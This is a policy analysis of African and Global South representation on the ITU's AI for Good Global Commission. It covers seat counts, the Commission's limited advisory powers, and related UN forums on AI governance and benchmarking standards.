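# Global South and African Representation on the AI for Good Global Commission

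## What the Commission is and what it can do

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched it in July 2026 with 44 founding members, most of them company executives, heads of state, ministers or heads of international agencies. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. The Commission meets once a year and issues calls to action, but it cannot make rules.

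Ministers from Nigeria, Namibia and Togo also have seats. What the four African governments can gain from their seats depends first on what the Commission can do, and its founding documents give fairly little detail about that.

### ITU and the Global South

ITU dates from 1865 and has 194 member states, as well as more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. It coordinates the global use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and it publishes technical standards, which are agreed specifications for building or testing a technology. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they can be widely adopted. Telephone numbers, for example, began as an ITU standard. Governments control the agency through a Plenipotentiary Conference held every four years, and a Council of 48 member states governs between conferences (ITU, 2026).

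AI is a newer line of work for ITU, which has held its AI for Good summits since 2017. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General grouped its AI activities under practical solutions, skills, and standards and policy.

"Global South" is a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It has no official list, and the term "developing" is not much more precise. For ticketing at the 2024 summit, AI for Good used a UN classification that counts Singapore, Qatar and China as developing. That classification is still embedded in the Commission's home page.

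These countries have a practical stake in who shapes the rules for AI. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General, gave an example at the 2026 summit. An English-speaking woman late in pregnancy asks a chatbot about swollen legs, and the answer will probably include a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. Another woman asks the same question in Kiswahili. Because AI systems often do worse in languages with little training data, she might hear that there is nothing to worry about. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, also put the adoption of AI in developed countries at more than twice the speed of the developing world, with 2.2 billion people still offline. (ITU's November count was 2 billion.)

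Somebody decides which languages a medical chatbot must pass a test in before a hospital can buy it. If everyone involved in that decision comes from a country where the English version works, the chatbot's failure in Kiswahili may never come up. Developing countries ask for more than representation, though. In July, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, pressed for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Financing and measurable progress are useful tests for the Commission too.

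### Launch and leadership

Axios reported the Commission's launch on 1 July 2026 in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, and ITU announced it the next day. The members, called Commissioners, first met in Geneva on 8 July, during that year's AI for Good summit. The Commission's stated aim is to help develop "responsible AI solutions" across sectors and borders while ensuring that developing countries take part, according to the launch text, which the African technology outlet ITEdgeNews carried as *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*.

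Kagame and Benioff co-chair the Commission for "an initial term", according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*, which does not give the term's length. In the Commission's *Strategic Overview*, a short founding document, ITU names Bogdan-Martin Permanent Vice-Chair and says it will provide the secretariat, the staff who prepare meetings and papers.

This arrangement probably matters more than the titles suggest. The Commission has 44 busy members and meets once a year, so most of its work will happen between meetings, through ITU's drafting of the agenda and texts. Kagame's chair is the most visible African position on the Commission, but it is temporary and does not include the drafting. In November 2026, ITU's member states gave Bogdan-Martin a second four-year term as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, as Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen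 Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

The size of the secretariat's staff is unclear. At its spring session, the Council divided a little over 11 million Swiss francs of the previous year's savings among many needs, including satellite filings, a programme for young professionals and short-term staffing for AI for Good. The staffing money is for the AI for Good platform as a whole, and ITU's summary does not break it down, but the allocation suggests a modest operation.

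### Convene, examine, advocate

On the Commission's *About Us* page, ITU uses three verbs to describe how the Commission works. "Convene" means bringing leaders together, with a regular meeting each year at the summit. "Examine" means studying how people, data, applications and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) work together. "Advocate" means issuing calls to action, which ITU defines as short statements of shared priorities with concrete initiatives.

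At the end of June, the convening paragraph listed government, business, civil society (organisations independent of governments and companies) and international institutions. By 19 August, it no longer included civil society. Between those dates, a protest began over the absence of civil society groups from the Commission.

The work falls into three focus areas:

- **AI Trust** concerns responsible development, and in particular how much intervention it needs and from whom.
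- **AI Access** is about closing gaps in infrastructure and skills, "with particular attention to developing countries".
- **AI Impact** is about picking the global problems that AI is best suited to and finding public and private commitments to speed up solutions.

Only the access area mentions developing countries. It is the obvious area for an African minister to press for action on, and the minister can quote the wording to the other Commissioners. But the promise is weak, because ITU attached no target, funding amount or date to it.

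In the *Strategic Overview*, ITU lists subjects for the Commission to explore, including the shortage of reliable data in multiple languages, access to infrastructure, and how the concentration of data and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems) affects AI development. A few companies own a great deal of compute, and several of them have seats on the Commission. In a serious discussion of concentration, the Commission's poorer members would therefore face people from whom they might want concessions. The Commissioners may not have that discussion, because the document does not commit them to any particular output on these subjects.

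### What a call to action can do

The Commission relies on others to act on its calls to action, and neither the *About Us* page nor the *Strategic Overview* obliges them to. If the Commissioners agreed next year that companies should test their chatbots' medical answers in the main African languages, the secretariat would publish a call to action. Google and Microsoft, which each have an executive on the Commission, could adopt the idea or not. Nigeria's government could write it into law, as it could have done without the Commission. ITU's standards experts could try to turn it into a specification, which would be voluntary. The two texts also don't set out a budget, a voting procedure, or a duty on Commissioners to report what they did about the previous year's call.

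A seat on the Commission gives a minister from Togo a chance to persuade, while ITU membership gives Togo a vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference. Each member state has one vote there, so Togo's counts as much as that of the United States, and the result directs the agency's work for four years.

That chance may still be worth having. Benioff told Axios that the group joins "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities", and few African ministers can otherwise count on regular meetings with the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. Those executives would be unlikely to join a body that could bind them. Axios doubted that the group could reach concrete goals while governments are so far apart on regulation, and thought it might have the most success in bringing AI to people without internet access. If so, the Commission's best prospects are in the area that African governments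 care about most, though success there would depend on investment rather than statements.

### Two other UN forums

The Commission arrived alongside two other new UN bodies on AI, and ITU presents it as a complement to both.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum open to all UN member states. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, it was set up in 2025 to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and help close the digital divides between and within countries. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of over 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The next is due in New York in May 2027.

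The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. It presented its first report at the Global Dialogue. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Neither of these can impose rules on a company either. Every African state can speak at the Global Dialogue, while four African governments have a place on the Commission. But the Commission is small enough for a single minister to be heard, which is harder in a forum as large as the Dialogue.

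### The first meeting

ITU's public account of what the Commissioners did on 8 July is one sentence in *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), which says they "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions" and highlighted AI's potential to address global challenges. IISD's summary of the week has nearly the same sentence.

Trust, access and solutions are the Commission's three focus areas, slightly reworded, and ITU had already listed those areas on an earlier version of its *About Us* page by 30 June, eight days before the meeting. So the published result of the meeting is that the Commissioners endorsed the focus areas the Commission already had. ITU's sentence on the meeting gives no sum of money or deadline and names no country or project. Benioff had talked beforehand about health, education, food security and disaster response,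 but none of these appear in the summary. In her keynote that day, Bogdan-Martin mentioned the Commission once, near the end, as a reason to be hopeful.

Other ITU initiatives had more results to report from the same week. Partner2Connect, a coalition that gathers pledges to connect people who are offline, passed its US$100 billion target. An advisory body on the resilience of submarine cables, which carry over 99 per cent of the world's data traffic, adopted a final report with recommendations.

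The cable group is a fair comparison because it is also advisory. ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee set it up in 2024, and by early 2026 it had approved recommendations on matters such as how to speed up repairs and where to route cables so that one break does less damage. This shows that an ITU advisory body can produce specific advice, but this one took about two years on a much narrower subject, so a first communiqué from the Commission without specific advice is not yet evidence of failure.

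### Since August 2026

In August the *About Us* page carried a notice that "New Commissioners are set to join". No names, work plan or report had been found by early December, though a quiet addition to a website in the autumn would be easy to miss. None of the ten headlines dated from 3 to 27 November on ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) page concerns the Commission.

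Most of those headlines concern the Plenipotentiary Conference, which ran in Doha from 9 to 27 November and set ITU's priorities for the next four years. On AI, delegates from 179 countries agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports these commitments but does not mention the Commission. The conference's provisional Final Acts might mention it, but only authorised ITU users can open them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

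One proposal at Doha could affect the Commission without naming it. The United States wanted to rewrite Resolution 214, the text on AI that ITU's members adopted in 2022, to prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. A week before the conference, Anthony Rutkowski, principal of Netmagic Associates, described the draft in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* and argued for keeping the existing resolution. Public accounts don't make clear what became of the proposal. If some version of it passed, the Commission's trust area would seem vulnerable, since it is hard to discuss how much intervention AI needs without discussing governance. The access area would be safer, because the conference expressly endorsed helping developing countries with AI skills.

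The Commissioners' next regular meeting is at the 2027 summit.

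## Who holds the 44 seats

Company leaders hold 27 of the Commission's 44 seats. National governments hold eight, and four of them are African. Africa is therefore well represented among the governments, but they hold less than a fifth of the seats.

ITU released the names at the launch, and ITEdgeNews published all of them. The table groups the names by the organisation listed beside each one, and companies by where they are headquartered.

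| Group | Seats | Commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 8 | Estonia (President Alar Karis), Iceland (President Halla Tómasdóttir), Kazakhstan (Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev), Namibia (Emma Theofelus), Nigeria (Bosun Tijani), Rwanda (President Paul Kagame), Singapore (Josephine Teo), Togo (Cina Lawson) |
| Global organisations | 5 | ITU (Doreen Bogdan-Martin), UN Development Programme (Alexander De Croo), UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency (Khaled El-Enany), World Intellectual Property Organization (Daren Tang), World Trade Organization, or WTO (Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala) |
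| African Union (AU) | 1 | Lerato Mataboge |
| Foundations and associations | 3 | The B Team (Jesper Brodin), GSMA (Vivek Badrinath), Human Technology Foundation (Eric Salobir) |
| Companies: United States | 12 | Amazon (Andy Jassy), Anthropic (Jack Clark), FedEx (Vishal Talwar), Fusion Fund (Lu Zhang), FYI.AI (will.i.am), Google (James Manyika), Microsoft (Brad Smith), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Pfizer (Albert Bourla), Qualcomm (Cristiano Amon), Salesforce (Marc Benioff), Social Capital (Chamath Palihapitiya) |
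| Companies: Europe | 8 | Accenture (Julie Sweet), Adecco (Denis Machuel), ArcelorMittal (Lakshmi Mittal), Bel (Cécile Béliot), London Stock Exchange Group (David Schwimmer), Orange (Christel Heydemann), Roche (André Hoffmann), Vodafone (Margherita Della Valle) |
| Companies: elsewhere | 7 | Bharti (India, Sunil Bharti Mittal), Cohere (Canada, Aidan Gomez), Grab (Singapore, Anthony Tan), MTN (South Africa, Ralph Mupita), Reliance (India, Mukesh Ambani), Sakana AI (Japan, Ren Ito), ZTE (China, Xu Ziyang) |

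### Doubtful cases

A few Commissioners could fit in more than one row. Each Commissioner is classified by organisation, regardless of nationality or earlier career, and an organisation counts as a company only if it trades or invests for profit.

That puts the GSMA among the associations, although it represents the mobile industry and its members' representatives elected MTN's Mupita deputy chair. Brodin appears on the list as chair of the B Team, a non-profit group of business leaders, and as an adviser to the IKEA Foundation. Salobir used to work in investment banking and is now a Dominican priest who runs a foundation on technology and ethics, according to the Commission's profile, *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*.

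A broader count of business interests that included the GSMA and the B Team would come to 29. A count below 27 seems hard to justify, and 23 seats are enough for a majority. *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), from the left-wing Spanish news site Insurgente, also gives 27.

Brodin and Salobir come closest to representing civil society. In an open letter, more than 45 organisations and experts called for much stronger representation. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) announced the letter in *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

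Fewer than half of the companies mainly sell AI models, cloud computing or chips. Others include Bel, which makes cheese, ArcelorMittal, which makes steel, and Pfizer and Roche, which make drugs. The mobile operators may matter most to African governments in the near term, because MTN, Orange, Vodafone and, through its Airtel business, Bharti already run networks on the continent. Operators can extend coverage or cut the price of data without waiting for a call to action.

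### Four, five, six or eight African seats

By the strictest count, which includes only members of national governments, Africa has four seats: Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo. Because they sit in government, these four are the only African Commissioners who can try to change a law or a budget at home.

Four of the eight governments on the Commission are African, whereas African countries make up 28 per cent of UN member states (54 of 193). But those four governments hold only 9 per cent of the Commission's 44 seats.

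Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, is the fifth. Her AU title is unrelated to her seat on the Commission. The AU is the only regional organisation on the list; the European Union, for example, has no seat. Mataboge can put forward positions agreed by the AU's 55 member states, many of which, such as Kenya and Senegal, have no Commissioner of their own. But she does not run a national health service or a telecoms regulator, so governments would still have to carry out whatever she supports. Jane Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, counts these five as the largest contingent of policymakers on the Commission.

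Mupita brings the count to six. MTN is an African company with African customers, and its business would benefit from many of the things African ministers want, such as wider internet access. But it answers to shareholders, and in its statement on the appointment, MTN Group (2026) also mentioned its target of 30 billion rand in "value-creation opportunities" over three to five years, with AI as a source of growth.

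A company's interests can also conflict with those of the governments represented on the Commission. MTN has sold shares to the public in its Nigerian and Rwandan businesses, according to the Commission's profile, *Commissioner — Ralph Mupita*. The Nigerian and Rwandan governments regulate those businesses. If the Commissioners discussed cheaper mobile data, Tijani and Mupita might well disagree, which a count of six African seats would not show.

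Whitehead (2026) counted eight African seats in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, an article for the news site iAfrica. The two additions are probably Okonjo-Iweala, who is Nigerian, and El-Enany, who is Egyptian. The article is tagged "WTO", which supports the guess about Okonjo-Iweala. El-Enany is less certain, because Google's Manyika comes from Zimbabwe and could be the eighth instead. Counting all three gives nine.

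Okonjo-Iweala was Nigeria's finance minister for seven years and is the first African to lead the WTO, according to *Commissioner — Dr. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala*. El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister, is UNESCO's second African leader and its first from an Arab country, according to *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*.

But neither of them represents an African country on the Commission. The WTO's founding agreement forbids its director-general from seeking or accepting instructions from any government, and UNESCO's constitution has a similar rule. In a statement carried by allAfrica, Okonjo-Iweala thanked the WTO's General Council and its 166 members for a second term. Those members include Nigeria, the United States, China and the European Union.

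If Nigeria wanted to charge customs duties on imported software and the United States objected, Tijani could argue Nigeria's case to the other Commissioners. Okonjo-Iweala would have to stay neutral because both countries are WTO members.

Counting by nationality also gives odd results elsewhere on the list. De Croo is a former prime minister of Belgium, Tang is from Singapore and Bogdan-Martin is American, but it would be strange to say that Belgium has a seat or that Singapore's government has two. The same reasoning applies to Nigeria and Egypt. Okonjo-Iweala probably understands Nigeria's budget better than most other commissioners do, which may be useful to Tijani, but it does not give Nigeria a second seat.

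For the question of what African governments can achieve on the Commission, then, the relevant number is four, or five with the AU.

### The rest of the Global South

Outside Africa, the governments with seats are Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore. Estonia and Iceland are not in the Global South, and the status of the other two is disputed. Under the UN classification on the Commission's website, both are developing countries. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world per head, but it belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Kazakhstan is much poorer but is not a member.

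Four to six of the eight governments are from the Global South, depending on the definition. If companies are classified by headquarters, the Global South holds eight seats on a narrow definition: the four African governments, the AU, MTN and the two Indian companies, Bharti and Reliance. A broad definition adds Kazakhstan, Singapore, Grab and ZTE, for a total of 12. Even 12 seats are only 27 per cent of the Commission, while the large majority of the world's people live in the Global South.

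The gaps are easier to agree on than the totals. No government from Latin America, South Asia or the Arab states has a seat, and none from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. (Singapore is formally on the UN's list of small island developing states, but its position is hardly that of Tuvalu.)

Some of these regions have a partial substitute. Entrepreneur India's *Sunil Mittal, Mukesh Ambani Among 40 Founding Members* (2026) led with the two Indian businessmen. Both run very large telecoms businesses and know the Indian market well, but neither can speak for India's government, let alone for Bangladesh or Nepal. El-Enany knows the Arab world but works for all of UNESCO's members.

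No organisation headquartered in Latin America has a seat. The Commissioner with the closest tie to the region is Amon, a Brazilian who runs the American chip company Qualcomm.

An Arab government may have nearly joined the commission. The day before ITU's announcement, Axios listed Saudi Arabia among the countries whose AI and technology policymakers would take part, but the published list has no Saudi member. There is no public explanation. Axios may have made a mistake, or the Saudi government may have pulled out or not confirmed in time.

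A Saudi minister could still be among the new Commissioners that ITU promised on the *About Us* page. Each new government from outside Africa would reduce the African share of governments, from a half to four in nine with one addition and to a third with four. The African share is therefore large partly because ITU has brought in so few governments so far.

### American and Chinese companies without their governments

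The United States has 12 companies on the Commission, more than the total number of governments on it. China has one, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat, and it is not publicly known whether ITU invited them.

This limits what the Commissioners can settle among themselves. For example, an African minister can ask Huang directly about prices or delivery times for Nvidia's products. But the US government decides which countries American companies may sell their most advanced chips to, so Huang cannot promise a change in export rules. ZTE's chief executive is in much the same position with the Chinese government's rules.

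The absence of the US and Chinese governments probably gives smaller states more speaking time, and it may keep the Commission from spending its one meeting a year on US-Chinese rivalry. But any agreement on a subject that either government controls would need a second negotiation elsewhere.

### Invitations

ITU invited at least one founding member, Singapore's Josephine Teo, according to *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* includes no regional quota or selection procedure, although ITU already allocates seats on its own Council by region.

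A more formal selection process produced a Scientific Panel with members from all five UN regions. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by ITU and two other UN bodies. Based on the countries listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. South Asia and the Arab states also have members.

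Eight of the panel's 40 members are African, which is close to Whitehead's count of eight out of 44. That count is a better comparison than the stricter ones because the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity, also do not represent governments. Nationality is a loose guide on the panel as well, because four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America.

It is less clear whether Commissioners serve as individuals or as holders of their offices. ITU's list gives each person's office, which suggests that the office matters, but the *Strategic Overview* does not settle whether a minister who loses the job keeps the seat, passes it to a successor or leaves it vacant. This matters more for ministers than for most other Commissioners. If Togo's president reshuffled the cabinet next spring, Togo might have no seat at the 2027 meeting, while Ambani would keep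 his.

### Seats and influence

A company majority would decide the outcome if the Commission voted, but it has no published voting rule, and a call to action depends more on willing participants than on a majority. All four African governments could agree that universities on the continent need cheaper computing power, but nothing would come of it unless Amazon, Google, Microsoft or someone else with data centres offered some. Jassy's one seat would therefore matter more in that discussion than the four African seats. If the Commission were discussing access to Nigerian patients' records for training a medical system, Tijani would be in the stronger position, because the companies would need Nigeria's permission.

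Preparation probably matters too. Before the first meeting, Singapore's ministry published what Teo would argue for, including AI rules that work across borders, and listed existing Singaporean programmes she could offer as models, such as the AI Verify testing scheme. A minister with a working programme gives the secretariat something specific to record. Singapore and Togo hold one seat each, so a seat count does not capture differences in what their ministers bring.

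Seat counts are better evidence of who is missing. Nobody on the Commission has the job of asking how a medical chatbot performs in Quechua, which millions of people speak in the Andes, or whether a Pacific island's only internet cable can support the services under discussion. A Commissioner might still raise these questions voluntarily on behalf of the people affected.

The best test of influence for those present would be to trace a minister's proposal to a call to action and then to something a company or government did, but the published result of the first meeting is too vague to trace to anyone.

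## The question put to Annalena Baerbock about real power for the Global South

At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock what the UN could do to give developing countries real power in setting the rules for AI, rather than just "a performative seat at the table". Baerbock, a former German foreign minister, was then president of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. She replied that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" and that finding agreement among them is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the exchange on 10 July in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* and counted her answer among the summit's most honest admissions.

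The question was about the UN as a whole. Baerbock was not a Commissioner, and the Commission came from ITU rather than the General Assembly. But the Commission had met for the first time that week, and the same doubt about real power applies to the four African governments on it.

UN leaders' own statements had more or less invited the question. In September 2025 Baerbock said that most of the world, "especially the Global South, is left on the sidelines" of AI, and that all nations needed "a place at the table", according to the United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. When the Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said it "gives every country a seat at the table", as ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) records. The UN can include every country fairly easily, but the questioner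 wanted to know what a government can do once it is included.

Part of Baerbock's answer is hard to interpret. Stokel-Walker writes that, looking at a world where a handful of states hold most AI capability, she went further and said, "We would never be able to build this again." She probably meant the UN. Earlier that week she had praised the founders who drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco, and diplomats often argue that today's governments could not agree to found such an organisation. On that reading, she was giving a reason to work with the existing UN. She could also have been referring to AI infrastructure, though "we" would then be an odd choice.

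Stokel-Walker names neither the questioner nor the session, and there seems to be no public recording or transcript that would identify them. Baerbock sat on a summit panel with Microsoft's Brad Smith, a Commissioner, according to GZERO Media's *Global Stage AI for Good Summit* (2026). But that panel was about humanitarian aid, and nothing else connects the question to it.

### India's market and Togo's

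Baerbock had given a more hopeful account on 6 July, at a press conference on the opening day of the Global Dialogue. A journalist asked what kept her up at night and whether the UN could really get AI under control. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Baerbock said governments did not have to wait for a structure that all 193 member states agree on. She said alliances of countries from different regions had moved the UN forward before, on climate and human rights, and that governments and companies could go first, alone or together.

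Baerbock's example was India. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had let people alter ordinary photographs of women and girls to make them appear undressed. She said India made clear that the app could not operate in its market on those terms, and the feature was gone "within a very short time". Indonesia and Malaysia also objected, temporarily blocking Grok over the same images, so it is hard to say how much India contributed to the change.

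The example works well for India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, but less well for Togo, which has about ten million. A company facing a threat from either government will compare the cost of changing its product with the value of the customers it might lose. If the change takes a few weeks of engineering, it is worth making for India but may not be for Togo, where few people pay for a chatbot. The company could leave Togo instead, and the Togolese would have neither the feature nor the chatbot.

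Togo might still benefit from India's pressure if the company removed the feature everywhere. If the company removed it only where it was illegal, Togo would need its own law and an authority able to detect violations.

Market pressure also works better for stopping something than for obtaining something. India could threaten to keep Grok out until the company removed the feature. But if Togo wanted a chatbot to answer medical questions properly in Ewe, one of its main languages, threatening to ban a product that hardly works in Ewe would put little pressure on the company.

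Baerbock's other suggestion, alliances, is more promising for small states. She gave no example, but Vanuatu is one. This country of around 300,000 people led the campaign that persuaded the General Assembly in 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice about states' duties on climate change. The court answered in 2025 that states have legal obligations to protect the climate. Its opinion is only advisory, but lawyers anywhere can cite it.

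Vanuatu's campaign could rely on climate treaties that governments had already signed and the court could interpret. A similar campaign on AI would have no global AI treaty to rely on, but Baerbock argued on 6 July that existing agreements, including the Genocide Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, should also be put into practice online. A group of small states could make that argument without a market like India's. It would help them more with abuses such as sexual deepfakes than with a shortage of computing power.

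African states could also combine their markets. The AU's members together have slightly more people than India, although they have less money to spend on AI. If they all set the same condition for chatbots, companies would have to take it seriously. But 55 governments would have to agree on the condition and then enforce it, which is a smaller version of the problem Baerbock described. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted experts across the continent and warned the Global Dialogue that Africa's many national and regional frameworks lack clear, enforceable continental mandates. Without such mandates, a company could choose the country with the loosest rules.

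### Why a treaty is unlikely for now

Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, was about as blunt as Baerbock. He said on a summit panel about AI oversight that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reported. In his view, that leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live.

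That is roughly how an AI rule reaches Togo today. A company in California writes a usage policy, perhaps adjusting it to satisfy regulators in a large market such as the European Union. The policy then applies to people who use the app in Lomé, though Togo's government may have had no contact with the company or the regulators.

Events since July support Lamanauskas. In September, US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On the same occasion, Guterres called for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Without the United States, such a framework would have a large gap, because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

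The Global South cannot currently have real power over AI's rules if that means helping to write binding global law, because nobody is writing such law. In the meantime, governments can have four other kinds of power: a vote or a voice in a forum open to everyone, a part in judging the evidence, a role in setting technical standards, and money. The Global South has some of each, very unevenly distributed.

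### A vote and a voice

Developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the General Assembly, so they can pass most resolutions if they vote together. This gives them real power over the UN itself. The Assembly created both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to a policy brief from the South Centre.

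A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments, which can ignore it. It cannot require Nvidia to sell chips to Rwanda or a company to test its chatbot in Ewe.

The Global Dialogue lets governments speak but does not give them even this kind of vote. ITU says it gives every government "an equal seat" and that developing countries, unlike observers, take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", but there were few outcomes to shape in the first year. When a journalist asked on 6 July what concrete result to expect, Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the two co-chairs, named a summary that the co-chairs would write themselves and a voluntary online platform for sharing existing projects.

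A co-chairs' summary is easier to produce than a negotiated text because governments don't have to agree to the wording, but this also means they aren't obliged to act on it.

The summary did cover a concern of developing countries. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, it finds that lasting gaps in "infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills" and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. It also puts building capacity ahead of access alone. For Togo, that would mean having people who can test, correct or reject a foreign medical chatbot, not just hospitals that subscribe to it.

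It is difficult to know who put this into the summary. In the written submissions before the Dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. That suggests governments had some influence on the text. But the published ranking groups all governments together, so it does not show whether Namibia's priorities differed from Norway's, and capacity-building is easy to endorse when nobody is asked to commit a specific amount of money.

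#### Who attended

Attendance was wide, but the reported counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. EEAS gave higher numbers, and Bogdan-Martin spoke of leaders from more than 160 countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports lower figures from the co-chairs, of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Some of the figures may count registrations and others actual attendees.

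The figure of 163 is probably the best one to use because it is the most precise and comes from the co-chairs' own record. It would mean that about 30 UN members were absent, which is still a large improvement on the recent past. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the other co-chair, recalled Guterres telling them that, not long ago, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs.

Using an equal seat also costs some countries more than others. An official from a ministry in Windhoek needs a flight, a hotel and a week away from a small team to attend the Dialogue, while diplomats based in Geneva can take a tram. The next session is in New York, one of the most expensive cities in the world for a visiting delegation. The African Observatory on Responsible AI asked the UN to pay for travel and to hold working sessions in African cities. It also asked the organisers to publish whose input had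 changed the final decisions, which would directly show whether a seat was useful or performative.

That session, in May 2027, may matter more than the first. López said member states would then decide on "common understandings" of AI governance, based on the summary and the Scientific Panel's report. Governments will have to agree on the wording, so an African government can try to block a sentence it dislikes, as can the United States.

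### Judging the evidence

The Scientific Panel's 40 experts decide which claims about AI have good evidence. This power is less obvious, but it can be considerable. If the panel reported that medical chatbots make dangerous mistakes in African languages, a health minister could cite the finding to a supplier, who would find it harder to dismiss than a complaint from one hospital.

People from the Global South are well represented on the panel, including eight Africans and one of its two co-chairs, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Their governments have no role on it, which was contested. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that these countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts.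 He says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

The Global North got most of what it wanted, and there are decent arguments for the result. A panel that depends on governments may soften findings they dislike. Oweke contrasts the AI panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. This gives developing countries a lot of control over the climate panel's text, but an assessment takes six or seven years. A six-year assessment of chatbots that began in 2020 would have been out of date well before it was published. The AI panel is supposed to report every year.

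Almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to keep big technology companies from influencing the panel, Oweke writes, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States, half the number of African members. Their employers have an obvious interest in what the panel finds. This does not show that the four are biased, and a panel without anyone who had worked on the largest AI systems would miss things.

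The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research, which creates a further difficulty for poorer countries. According to Oweke, industry pays for much AI research and steers it towards commercial uses, and Baerbock said in 2025 that a handful of companies control nearly half of it. If 500 studies test chatbots in English and two test them in Ewe, the panel can report a great deal about English but can only report that the evidence on Ewe is thin. The panel's eight African members are likely to notice that gap, which is valuable, but somebody else has to pay for the missing studies.

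The African Observatory on Responsible AI proposed that the panel lead regular region-by-region reviews of the evidence on subjects such as access, testing and public opinion. The panel's task does not seem to rule this out. The panel can publish shorter thematic briefs in addition to its annual reports, and a brief on African languages would be reasonable.

### Technical standards

Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau, argued at the summit that international standards are the most practical place to start cooperating on AI governance. In March 2025, ITU adopted one such standard, Recommendation F.748.44, which sets out how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that chatbots and many other products run on. Its supporters call it the first international standard of its kind. They are now turning it into a working test system, and an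 international initiative to develop it further began during the summit week.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and whoever designs it decides which abilities count. If a testing system for medical chatbots includes 1,000 questions in English and Mandarin and none in Kiswahili, a model that fails badly in Kiswahili can still get an excellent score. A hospital in Kenya that asks suppliers for a certificate will receive one, but will learn very little from it about how well the chatbot works for its own patients.

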